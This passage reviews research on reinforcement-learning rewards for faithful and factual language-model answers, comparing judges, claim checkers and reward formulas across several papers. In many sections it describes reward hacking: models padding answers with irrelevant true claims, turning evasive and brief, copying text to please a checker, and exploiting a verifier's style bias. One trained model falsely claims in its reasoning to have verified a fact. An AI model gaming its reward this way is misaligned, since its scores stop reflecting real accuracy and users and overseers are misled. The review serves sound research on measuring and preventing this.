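In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at Huawei trained one judge to assess both faithfulness and writing, then used it to train generators. They tried to improve both qualities at once because a generator that learns only to avoid unsupported statements may become dull, and one that learns only to write well may invent things.

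The judge started as Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. It learned to assess faithfulness from the summarisation and question-answering parts of RAGTruth, giving a verdict on each response and listing the unsupported passages. Its reward was

- 0 if the output had the wrong format;
- 1 if the format was right but the verdict was wrong;
- 1 + span F1 if both were right.

For writing, it compared pairs of responses and earned 2 points for choosing the preferred one, or 1 if only the format was right.

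On RAGTruth's test responses, the judge's verdicts had an F1 of 78.1, compared with 74.6 for the original Qwen3-4B and 66.4 after ordinary training. Rewarding the judge for finding the right passages raised its span F1 from 44.4 to 50.4, but its verdict F1 by only 0.7. It also increased the verdicts' precision and slightly reduced their recall, as expected from the asymmetry that Su and colleagues found.

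The judge's recall on summaries was 60.8%, so it missed about 39 of every 100 summaries in which people had found an unsupported passage. GPT-4o missed only about 14, but half of the summaries it flagged were false positives. Low recall is especially dangerous in a reward because a generator can learn to make the errors that the judge misses.

The generator's reward depends on whether the judge marks anything:

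R = 1 + writing reward, if it marks nothing

R = −(marked characters / all characters), if it marks something.

The writing reward comes from comparing the response with a reference answer. An unfaithful response receives no writing reward, so good style cannot make up for a detected error. If the judge marks 40 characters of a 400-character summary as unsupported, the reward is −0.1. Shortening the marked passage to 20 characters raises the reward only to about −0.05, while removing the passage raises it to 1 plus the writing reward.

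Yu and colleagues trained the generators with GRPO and a KL penalty, using 2,217 summarisation tasks, 1,452 questions and 3,000 creative-writing prompts. Creative prompts made up 95% of the training mix at the start and 5% at the end. These are the results for a generator that also started as Qwen3-4B, in percent:

| Training | Summaries judged unfaithful | Answers judged unfaithful | Creative-writing score | General score |
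|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34 | 3.29 | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Faithfulness reward only | 0.72 | 0.98 | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Writing reward only | 24.31 | 2.66 | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Average of both rewards | 3.73 | 0.90 | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| HARPO | 1.08 | 1.02 | 27.54 | 12.35 |

The rewards conflict. Training only for writing more than tripled the share of summaries judged unfaithful, while training only for faithfulness lowered both writing scores and quickly made responses shorter. HARPO improved on the untrained model in all four columns, as it did for four other models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

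However, the judge that supplied the reward also produced both columns of faithfulness results. The test documents for the summaries come from a leaderboard run by the company Vectara. The paper labels the summary column "HHEM", the name of Vectara's classifier, but that classifier did not judge the summaries. HARPO reduced the number of summaries judged unfaithful from 61 to 9 out of 831. If the judge missed 39% of unfaithful summaries both before and after training, and raised no false alarms, the true shares would be about 12% and 2%. But the share it misses may well rise during training. Yu and colleagues advise readers to keep the shared judge in mind.

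The writing scores come from the public benchmark Arena-Hard-v2.0 and its official scoring program. They are not fully independent of the reward either, because the judge learned its writing preferences from the same benchmark.

The order of the training tasks also had a large effect. When creative and faithfulness tasks came in random order, the judge found 4.09% of the summaries unfaithful, slightly more than after training on the average of the two rewards. When the creative tasks came last, it found 9.64% unfaithful, more than before training. HARPO's low rate of unfaithful summaries therefore depends heavily on finishing with faithfulness tasks. Yu and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

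### Long sources and shrinking answers

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about much longer sources. They selected 2,000 web texts of 32,000 to 80,000 characters and had a language model write a question about each. Some asked for a summary, others for a comparison or an explanation of the text's reasoning.

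A large open model, GPT-OSS-120B, splits each answer into claims and checks them against the text. The reward is

R = claim score − 0.2 × format penalty − 0.2 × density penalty.

The claim score is 1 if the text supports every claim and 0 otherwise. The density penalty is 1 for an answer with no extra detail, 0.5 for one with some and 0 for a rich, comprehensive one. On FACTS Grounding, a test of answers based on supplied documents, two models changed as follows:

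| Model | Fully supported answers | Supported claims | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, before training | 35.0% | 85.2% | 14.2 |
| MiMo-7B, after training | 79.4% | 94.0% | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 47.1% | 83.6% | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 79.4% | 93.1% | 4.2 |

For MiMo-7B, the average number of unsupported claims per answer fell from about 2.1 to 0.3, but supported claims also fell, from about 12 to 5. Wang and colleagues call it reward hacking when a model is evasive and gives brief, uninformative answers.

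A penalty of 0.2 may be too weak to prevent this. For example, if each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a bare answer with 4 claims is fully supported 81% of the time and receives an average reward of 0.61 after the penalty. A rich answer with 14 claims is fully supported 49% of the time and receives an average reward of 0.49.

Wang and colleagues compared the density penalty with two alternatives, and each had a cost:

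- The density penalty kept training stable and accuracy high, but answers remained short.
- The second method gave a reward when a language model judged the new answer more informative than one from the untrained model. It did not meaningfully increase the number of claims. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge preferred the shorter answers because the original ones contained so many hallucinations.
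- The third method rewarded the number of claims relative to the untrained model's answer. This made answers longer late in training but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests of long answers. The count included unsupported claims, so inventing a claim could raise this part of the reward.

The training also included short questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for declining to answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for a wrong format. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% and its correct answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. MiMo-7B first learned to withhold wrong answers, and its accuracy began to rise only later.

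The judge that supplied the training reward also scored FACTS Grounding. For long answers written from memory, Wang and colleagues used a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. On LongFact, one test of such answers, the share of Qwen3-4B's claims judged correct rose from 89.9% to 97.3%, while the number of claims per answer fell from 22.6 to 14.7. This is better evidence of improved accuracy than the FACTS Grounding result, but it concerns factuality, not faithfulness to a supplied text. On FActScore, another such test, the share of answers judged fully correct rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but refusals counted as fully correct and the trained model refused about 30% of the questions.

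### Whether a better detector makes a better reward

A generator can exploit even an accurate detector, so a high score on a detection test does not guarantee a good reward. To test whether better detectors make better rewards, researchers would have to train the same generator with several detectors and have people check the results. Yu and colleagues built several versions of their judge but do not compare them as rewards. Wang and colleagues got worse results with Gemini Flash as the training judge than with the stricter GPT-OSS-120B. *TruthRL* (2025) concludes that a good verifier matters as much as the design of the reward. These results suggest that the choice of judge matters, but they do not show that a judge's score on a detection test predicts its value as a reward.

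No published study seems to have had people check the faithfulness of a generator after reinforcement learning with a passage-marking judge. The closest is *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to write discharge instructions from hospital notes. A detector marked suspect passages in a draft, and the model revised them. Training then used the draft and revision as a preference pair, making the revision more likely than the draft, instead of rewarding newly sampled texts.

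Clinicians who did not know which model had written each text found 29 hallucinations from the original Llama model and 15 from the trained one. They also rated the trained model's instructions as more relevant, so it had not just learned to omit important content. All the improvement was in unsupported statements, which fell from 21 to 7. Statements that contradicted the notes stayed at 8, although revising drafts with the same detector had reduced them to 1.

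This study also compared two detectors. Revisions guided by MedAlign, a prompted language model, left 22 hallucinations, compared with 25 for MedCat, a program that matches medical terms. But the best trained model was trained on revisions guided by MedCat. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the detector that works best for correcting texts may not work best for training.

Outside medicine, *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reported a less encouraging result when different judges checked the effect of a faithfulness reward for answers based on retrieved documents. The reward's checker marked sentences the model wrote itself as unsupported 3.2 to 3.7 times as often as copied ones, so a model could easily raise its reward by copying. Every existing method tested raised the reward, but two language models that compared whole answers did not prefer any method's answers to the untrained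 model's. A new reward that gives credit only for sentences the model writes itself did better than those methods, but only matched the untrained model.

The gap can be much wider when the aim is unusual. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a detector to reward a generator for writing hallucinations that were hard to detect, which were then meant to train the detector. Without safeguards, the generator earned the maximum average reward of 1.0 by writing faithful answers instead, and a manual check of ten outputs found no hallucinations.

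## A reward built from claims checked on the web: Chen et al. at Meta (2025)

Most of the rewards described so far compare a text with a source or a reference. A question such as "Who is Leon Wildes?" comes with neither, so a program that rewards long answers for accuracy has to search for evidence. It splits the answer into claims and looks each one up, which measures factuality instead of faithfulness.

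In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, first released in August 2025, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2026) used such a check as a reward for reinforcement learning. Their method raised the average factual precision of a small Llama model from 45.0% to 68.1%. In their experiments, the reward that produced the best factual scores also produced the answers a judge liked least.

### Splitting an answer into claims

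The usual starting point is FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed for short biographies. A language model breaks the text into atomic facts, short sentences that each contain one piece of information. The score is the share of these facts that Wikipedia supports. "Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, was born in London in 1816" contains four facts, and only the year is wrong, so it scores 0.75.

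When people checked the biographies, at about $4 each, ChatGPT scored 58.3%. An automatic version came within 2 points of the human scores. The measure does not include recall, so a model can score well by writing very little. It also excludes responses in which the model declines to answer.

The human checkers could also label a fact as irrelevant, and did so for 14.8% of the facts from PerplexityAI, a system with web search that often copied results about something else. The human scores counted these facts against the system, but a program that checks only whether a fact is supported would count the true ones in its favour.

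Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) adapted the method to other kinds of text in *VERISCORE*. Their measure, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state, and skips opinions, advice and fiction. It uses each claim as a Google query, and a language model compares the claim with up to ten search results.

In a test with 320 claims, human checkers found that the search results supported 55%, contradicted 2.8% and left the rest undecided. Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged the contradicted and undecided claims into one category, "unsupported". An obscure truth that the search misses therefore counts the same as a falsehood, so training on this score favours well-documented facts. The "hallucination rate" that Chen et al. report is the share of unsupported claims.

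VeriScore combines precision and recall into an F1 score. It measures recall as the number of supported claims divided by a target K, capped at 1, where K is the median number of claims in the responses being compared. With K at 20, an answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 has an F1 of 0.9, while an answer with four claims, all supported, has an F1 of 0.33. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

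### Preference pairs ranked by factual precision

Checking claims on the web takes time, so researchers at first did it before training. They sampled several answers to each question, scored them and formed pairs of a better and a worse answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model on these fixed pairs by minimising

loss = −log σ( β × [ log-ratio of the better answer − log-ratio of the worse answer ] ).

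The log-ratio is the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become since the start of training, and σ turns any number into a probability. The loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. Training requires no new samples or scores.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used FActScore to rank the pairs. In biographies written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, the average number of incorrect facts fell from 5.19 with ordinary training to 2.00, and the number of correct facts rose from 12.19 to 17.06. They also tried ranking answers by the model's own confidence, measured by asking it about each fact 20 times and counting how often it gave the most common answer. This method required no outside evidence and cut incorrect facts to 2.06, but correct facts fell slightly, to 11.31.

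They had people check some of the results from an older Llama model. By the human count, the accuracy of its biographies rose from 58.2% to 84.6%, while FActScore rose from 66.9% to 92.1%. FActScore was therefore 7 to 9 points too high, but it showed almost the same gain. On medical questions FActScore was too low, and it overstated the gain, at 27 points compared with 18 by the human count.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found that training a model to prefer answers based on retrieved documents can make it less accurate. Letting a model consult documents raised the FActScore of its biographies from 39.1 to 55.4. But after the same model was trained to prefer these biographies to its own, its score without the documents fell from 39.1 to 23.5. Training on pairs made entirely from the model's own answers gave a score of 41.6. The likely reason is that the documents contained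 facts the model did not know, so training taught it to write specific details whether or not it knew them.

Lin and colleagues also criticised Tian et al. for ignoring how well the trained model followed instructions. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on both pairs ranked by factual precision and pairs ranked by helpfulness, using the factual pairs only for questions that called for facts. FActScore on biographies was 5.6 points higher than with standard training, and a GPT-4 judge preferred the new model's answers on general instructions 51.2% of the time, so factual precision improved without a loss of helpfulness.

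### Reasoning models with more unsupported claims

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Most were trained to do this by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer. Chen and colleagues compared two such models from early 2025 with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7% precision, against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B averaged 38.3%, against 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. GPT-4o still preferred the reasoning models' answers in 55% and 68% of comparisons, so its preferences are a poor guide to accuracy.

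Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, offer an explanation for the problem. They consider a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A sampled answer then provides a training signal only if it is correct, which happens with probability p. The variance of the signal, relative to the square of its average, is (1 − p)/p. At p = 0.01 this is 99, so typical fluctuations are about ten times the average signal. The model must also keep trying varied answers to find a rewarded one, and this randomness can produce false statements. A model that always gives the same wrong answer always receives zero, so the reward does not move it away from that answer.

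These arguments show why rewarding only the final answer may fail to remove falsehoods, but they explain less convincingly why a model would become less accurate than before. A simpler explanation, which Li and Ng also give, is that the reward ignores the reasoning, so when a false step happens to lead to the right answer, training makes that step more likely along with the rest of the response. When they examined 200 questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, most of the errors came from false reasoning steps.

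The pattern is not universal. In their own results, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was more truthful than GPT-4o on all three tests.

Their remedy, FSPO, checks each sentence of the reasoning against Wikipedia passages supplied with the question. A sentence scores 1 if the passages entail it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. FSPO adds the average score to the reward for the final answer. It also changes the sign of the advantage for some tokens. If a response has an advantage of +0.8 but one sentence contradicts the evidence, the tokens in that sentence receive −0.8. If the response has a negative advantage, the tokens in its supported sentences receive a positive one.

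FSPO improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 48.0% to 83.0% at telling correct answers from hallucinated ones, and from 38.2% to 58.4% on questions that invite common misconceptions. But the method requires evidence for every question and a short answer known in advance, and a request for a biography has neither.

### Three terms in the reward

Chen et al. dealt with such open questions by running VeriScore during training. For an answer with T claims, of which F are supported, the reward is

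R = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × win,

or −1 if the response has the wrong format. The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards the detail level, the number of supported claims, with diminishing returns. "Win" is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the model before training, and 0 otherwise.

Chen et al. added the last term because of a problem in early experiments. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model answered that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and had high precision, but almost none of it was about Wildes. Chen et al. also describe an extreme case in which a model answers every question with the same Wikipedia article.

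The judge is the untrained Llama model. It writes an answer to the question and then judges whether that answer or the policy's is better. It is instructed not to check facts, which keeps this term separate from the other two.

Here are the rewards for three hypothetical answers, using natural logarithms and μ = 0.1:

| Answer | F/(T + 1) | log(1 + F) | Win | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 0.01 | Reward, λ = 0.1 |
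|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One true claim | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.569 |
| 45 true claims out of 50, relevant | 0.882 | 3.83 | 1 | 0.982 | 1.021 | 1.365 |
| Recital of 50 true claims, irrelevant | 0.980 | 3.93 | 0 | 0.980 | 1.020 | 1.374 |

The bare answer scores badly in every column. The recital scores within 0.002 of the useful answer when λ is 0 or 0.01, and higher than it when λ is 0.1. A win adds only about as much reward as ten points of precision, so if the useful answer had 44 true claims instead of 45, the recital would score higher in all three columns.

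So the formula alone does not rule out recitals. It probably works because GRPO compares four answers to the same question, and a model that starts out answering the question will rarely produce a recital. When four ordinary answers have similar precision, a bonus of 0.1 can easily determine which ones training makes more likely.

The 1 in the denominator does more than prevent division by zero. Adding a claim that has probability q of being supported raises the expected value of the first term whenever

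q > F/(T + 1).

Even with λ at zero, the reward discourages very short answers because of the extra 1. With ordinary precision, F/T, an answer with one true claim can't raise its score by adding another, and lowers it if the new claim is unsupported. With the extra 1, adding a second claim raises the expected score if the claim is more likely than not to be supported. The effect is slight for longer answers. With 45 true claims out of 50, another claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is above 88%, compared with 90% under ordinary precision.

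### From two minutes to five seconds

The original VeriScore program takes about two minutes per response because it processes sentences and claims mostly one at a time. Chen and colleagues send all the sentences to the claim extractor at once, run the web searches in parallel and then check all the claims together. This cuts the time to under five seconds, using 32 high-end GPUs for the checking alone.

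Chen et al. trained on about 4,000 questions with four answers each. Scoring those 16,000 answers one at a time would take about 22 days at two minutes per answer, or 22 hours at five seconds. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a separate attempt to speed up the same measure.

### The best factual scores and the worst answers

Chen et al. started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which does not normally reason before answering. To teach it to do so, they prompted it to think about which dates, names and numbers it was sure of, sampled ten responses to each of 3,000 questions, and trained it on the most precise response to each. This raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but cut the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5. Chen et al. then applied GRPO with different versions of the reward.

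The results below are averages over the six question sets. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the answer over the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
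| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail together gave the highest precision and many more supported claims, but the lowest win rate. When Chen and colleagues read the answers, they found that the model had padded them with true, general statements that had little to do with the question. Such statements are easy to get right and easy to confirm with a web search, so they raise both factual scores.

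The relevance term raised the win rate by 10.9 points and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. Padding returned when detail received ten times as much weight, as one would expect from the third column of rewards in the earlier example.

The paper's main model was trained on precision and relevance, with λ set to zero, so the detail term contributed nothing to the headline result, which includes a 23% increase in supported claims over the original model. Detail also rose when precision was the only reward. The extra 1 in the denominator may have helped, since training began from a model that wrote fairly short answers.

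The effect of the small detail weight is harder to explain. With λ at 0.01, going from 30 supported claims to 38 adds only about 0.002 to the reward. Small incentives can build up over many updates. But the paper reports only one result for each setting, so some of the difference between the rows may be due to chance.

### Compared with preference training

Chen and colleagues also trained the same starting model with DPO, on 3,700 pairs of answers that differed in precision but were of similar length. The DPO model reached a precision of 67.8%, almost the same as the main model's 68.1%. It averaged 25.7 supported claims per answer, but its win rate was only 37.8%.

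Chen et al. credit their method's higher win rate to both the reward and the use of fresh samples during training. The two effects can be roughly separated using the ablation. The DPO pairs were ranked by precision alone, so the closest comparison is GRPO with the precision reward, which had a win rate of 43.5%. By this comparison, about 6 of the 17 points between DPO and the main model came from the change of training method and 11 from the relevance term. Nobody has tried DPO in this setup with pairs that also take relevance into account, as Lin et al. did in theirs.

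### What nobody checked

Chen et al. used the same kind of score as the reward and to measure the result. They computed it with a general Llama model with 70 billion parameters in training and with the original VeriScore models in the evaluation. Using different models guards against the quirks of one model, but not against weaknesses of the method, such as how it treats claims that the search cannot settle or errors that many websites repeat. The win rate has a similar problem, because the relevance term rewarded the model for winning the same kind of comparison, with a weaker judge.

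Chen et al. had no people check the answers and give cost as the reason, citing Min et al.'s estimate of $4 per response. At that price, checking 100 answers each from the original and trained models would cost about $800. Tian et al.'s earlier human check makes it likely that much of the gain is real, but Tian et al. trained their model on preference pairs, and it had less opportunity to exploit the score.

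The results also varied a good deal around these averages. On biographies, the trained model's precision was still only 47.1%. On the hardest set of questions, precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8%, but the win rate was 47.1%, so the judge slightly preferred the original answers.

Two answers in the paper about Bellevue Hospital in New York show the change in style. The original model names a founder and gives exact dates and death tolls for a riot and a fire, and much of this is invented. The trained model leaves out most of these details, but it gives the hospital's address twice and adds that, like many hospitals, Bellevue treated patients during the COVID-19 pandemic. In its reasoning, it also writes that it has verified the address before, although it has no search tool.

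### A checklist in place of web search

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) did all the searching before training. They developed their method, KLCF, at the Chinese company Baidu. For each question, they sampled eight answers from the untrained model, checked the claims against Wikipedia and collected the supported ones in a checklist, leaving out duplicates and unimportant items. They used both supported and refuted claims to train a small model that estimates, without searching, whether a claim is true.

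During training, the reward for an answer combines three scores:

- recall, the share of checklist items that the answer states correctly;
- checklist precision, the number of items it states correctly divided by the number it states correctly or contradicts;
- truthfulness, the small model's average score for all the claims in the answer.

Suppose the checklist has ten items, and an answer gets six right, contradicts two and omits two. Recall is 0.6 and checklist precision is 0.75. If the average truthfulness score is 0.8, the weights that worked best (a quarter each for recall and precision, and a half for truthfulness) give 0.74. The full reward also includes smaller terms for length, format and general quality.

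The checklist offers some protection against padding because its items come from answers to the same question. Adding true remarks about immigration law to an answer about Leon Wildes would not raise recall, though it could still raise the truthfulness score.

These results are for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. LongFact is one of the question sets Chen et al. used, and Factory is a set of especially hard questions.

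| Reward | LongFact recall | LongFact precision | LongFact win rate | Factory precision | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist only | 72.9% | 67.2% | 95.0% | 26.6% | 81.5% |
| Truthfulness only | 63.3% | 79.3% | 36.8% | 49.2% | 15.3% |
| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 94.6% | 35.0% | 65.5% |

The pattern Chen et al. found also appears here, with a different model and reward. Training for truthfulness alone gave the highest precision but by far the lowest win rates.

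The win rates near 95% are less impressive than they look because the opponent was a base model that had never been trained as an assistant and had only ten examples to imitate. Its precision on LongFact was already 68.5%, so the full reward raised precision by only 1.9 points, and most of the improvement was in recall. In a fairer test, Li and colleagues started from a model that could already reason and answer questions. KLCF won 79.3% of comparisons on LongFact, while a reward based on FActScore alone won 29.6%.

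After a one-off preparation of 20 hours, KLCF took 2.0 seconds per answer to compute the reward, compared with 10.9 seconds for a parallel version of VeriScore. However, its checklist contains only what the model could already state before this training. KLCF therefore teaches a model to express more of its knowledge and invent less, but does not teach it new facts.

### Weighting each verdict by its reliability

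All these rewards are computed as if the checker's verdicts were correct. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, try to estimate how reliable each verdict is. Like FSPO, their method checks the model's reasoning against supplied Wikipedia passages and trains on questions with short answers, so it has not been tested as a reward for long answers checked on the web.

A checker gives each claim a support score between 0 and 1, which FARCA rescales to a value r between −1 and 1. The program then removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and runs the check again. If the verdict changes a lot, it presumably rested on that sentence. If it hardly changes, the checker may have relied on something else, such as its own assumptions. The size of the change, Δ, determines a weight

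w = σ( (Δ − 0.16) / 0.2 ),

and the tokens that express the claim receive the advantage

(1 − w) × A + w × r × |A|,

where A is the advantage of the whole response.

Suppose a response has an advantage of +1 but contains a claim with r = −0.8. If removing the key sentence moves r to 0, then Δ is 0.8, w is 0.96, and the claim's tokens receive −0.73. If r moves only to −0.76, then w is 0.35 and the tokens receive +0.36, so the program penalises the claim only when the verdict depends on identifiable evidence.

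This rule can reward invented details. When the passages do not mention a detail, removing a sentence changes nothing, so the rule treats the correct verdict "unsupported" as unreliable. With r at −0.9 and no change, the tokens in the example would receive +0.41, and the invented detail would become more probable. FARCA should therefore work better against claims that contradict the evidence than against claims that add to it. Additions made up most of the remaining errors in the summaries that Roit et al. examined.

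The measured benefit is small. On four tests of hallucination, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters averaged 25.4 with FARCA and 23.2 with ordinary GRPO on the same data. Either giving every verdict full weight or spreading the signal over whole sentences lowered FARCA's average to 24.4. FSPO did worse than ordinary GRPO on all four tests, despite its strong results in the original paper. Xie and colleagues attribute this to FSPO giving true and false claims in the same sentence the same signal.

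## An all-or-nothing reward, and rewards for saying "I don't know" (2025 and 2026)

A reward for factual precision gives partial credit, so a policy can make up for a false claim by adding true ones. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), removed the partial credit. Its reward is 1 if a verifier finds nothing in the answer that contradicts a set of web documents, and 0 otherwise. Training with this reward cut the share of unsupported claims in long answers by Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 61.9% to 37.5%. A judge rated the model's answers to general requests about as highly as before.

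"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also earns a reward of 1. Most training on short factual questions instead gives it the same reward as a wrong answer. How a reward ranks abstaining against right and wrong answers determines how sure a model should be before it answers.

### One verdict on the whole answer

The training questions came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. For each question, the team searched Google using the answer in the dataset and saved up to ten web pages. During training, a program finds the eight passages in these pages that best match the policy's answer. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then uses these passages to give a single verdict on the whole answer. This is two to four times as fast as VeriScore, which extracts and checks each claim separately.

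The verifier is instructed to pass an answer that contains information missing from the documents, as long as nothing contradicts them. An all-or-nothing reward probably needs this leniency. When people checked VeriScore's claims, they found 55% supported and 2.8% contradicted. At those rates, an answer with 30 independent claims would pass 43% of the time if it only had to avoid contradictions. If every claim needed support, it would almost never pass, and GRPO would have nothing to learn from.

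The drawback is that an invented detail passes if the saved pages don't cover it. The search for those pages started from an answer the policy didn't write, so they are less likely to cover details that appear only in the policy's own answer.

### The best policy under this reward

Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Consider the distribution that gives each answer y the probability

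p*(y) = probability under the starting model × e^(r/β) / Z,

where r is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it into the objective gives

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model) = β × log Z − β × KL(policy, p*).

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive, so the best policy is p*.

A reward of 1 or 0 multiplies the probability of every passing answer by e^(1/β)/Z and that of every failing answer by 1/Z, so passing answers keep their frequencies relative to each other. Chen, Asai and colleagues used a β of 0.001 for Qwen3-8B, which makes e^(1/β) so large that failing answers practically disappear. In theory, the result is the starting model with its failing answers removed.

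Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, says "I don't know" 5% of the time and is wrong 75% of the time, and the verifier catches every wrong answer. The best policy answers correctly 80% of the time and abstains 20% of the time, which keeps the starting model's 4 to 1 ratio of correct answers to abstentions. If the starting model abstains 5% of the time on a question but never answers it correctly, the best policy always abstains.

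In theory, then, right answers never become less frequent. In practice they did, slightly. These results for Qwen3-8B on PopQA, a set of short questions about more and less well-known subjects, follow from the rates in the paper:

| | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.4% | 8.4% | 71.2% |
| After training | 18.0% | 55.2% | 26.8% |

The formula treats each question separately, but a network has to generalise to new questions and does not always distinguish those it can answer correctly from those it can't. It therefore loses some right answers along with the wrong ones. When the instructions required a best guess, accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after, so training had not erased the facts.

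The abstract reports 44.4% fewer wrong answers on PopQA and 21.7% fewer on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both figures are differences in percentage points (from 71.2% to 26.8%, and from 50.0% to 28.3%). The relative reductions are 62% and 43%.

### Why long answers still get shorter

The reward does not depend directly on length, but longer answers are less likely to pass. If each claim has a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others, an answer with 5 claims passes 59% of the time and one with 30 claims passes 4% of the time. Suppose 10% of the starting model's answers have 5 claims and 90% have 30. The 5-claim answers then make up 61% of the answers that pass, and therefore 61% of the best policy's answers.

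Qwen3-8B's biographies became much shorter, with the average number of claims falling from 30.0 to 13.6. Correct claims hardly changed, going from 8.8 to 8.6, while incorrect ones fell from 21.2 to 5.0. Cutting claims at random would have left only about 4 correct ones, so the model had some ability to identify doubtful claims.

An all-or-nothing reward sometimes preserves less detail than this. When Wang, Yang and colleagues trained MiMo-7B with one, the number of supported claims in its answers fell by more than half. Their judge required support for every claim, a stricter test that favours short answers more strongly.

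### Compared with other rewards

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained the same model in several other ways. DPO used pairs of answers ranked by factual precision, and the "quality" reward was a language model's rating of the whole answer. In the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard tests, a judge compares answers to general requests.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Unsupported claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
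|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 18.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 18.3 |
| Quality reward | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 18.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 17.9 |

For long answers, the all-or-nothing reward was only 3.1 points better than the VeriScore reward, and nearly all of that difference came from biographies. On the other set of long answers, which covers a wider range of subjects, 29.2% and 29.5% of claims were unsupported with the two rewards. The rewards differed more in the judge's preferences, as the AlpacaEval score fell by 12.5 points with the VeriScore reward and by 0.8 with the all-or-nothing reward.

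The factual scores for long answers are fairly convincing because the evaluation was stricter than the reward. It used different models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and counted a claim as correct only if documents supported it, so a policy that had learned to invent details the verifier could not contradict would have scored badly. However, no human evaluators checked the answers.

### Does an all-or-nothing reward resist hacking?

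Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that a binary reward inherently resists reward hacking, because a policy cannot earn partial credit by changing its style. Their comparison with VeriScore supports this less than it appears to, because the all-or-nothing reward beat a version of the VeriScore reward with a known flaw. They describe that version as the share of claims that the documents support, with no term for relevance or detail. Chen et al. at Meta had already found that rewarding precision alone led to answers the judge disliked, and that a relevance term corrected this, but the experiment did not include the corrected version. The flaw did less damage to the smaller Qwen3-4B, which lost only 3.3 points on AlpacaEval.

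The stopping rule also makes the methods harder to compare. The team stopped a run if a saved version of the model had lost more than 10% on any test of general ability, and they reported results on the same tests, so a method could look harmless partly because training stopped in time. They stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000, but the model they report had already lost 23% of its AlpacaEval score. An earlier version might have kept more of that score, probably with a smaller factual gain.

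Their variants show that a binary score is not enough, since only a single yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer worked. When they converted VeriScore to 1 or 0 with a cut-off at 0.5, the quality of answers still fell. A policy can pass such a cut-off by padding, because up to half the claims may be unsupported. Rewarding the share of claims that the documents did not contradict led to correct but less relevant statements. Asking the same verifier to rate the whole answer from 0 to 10 led the policy to exploit the verifier's bias towards certain styles.

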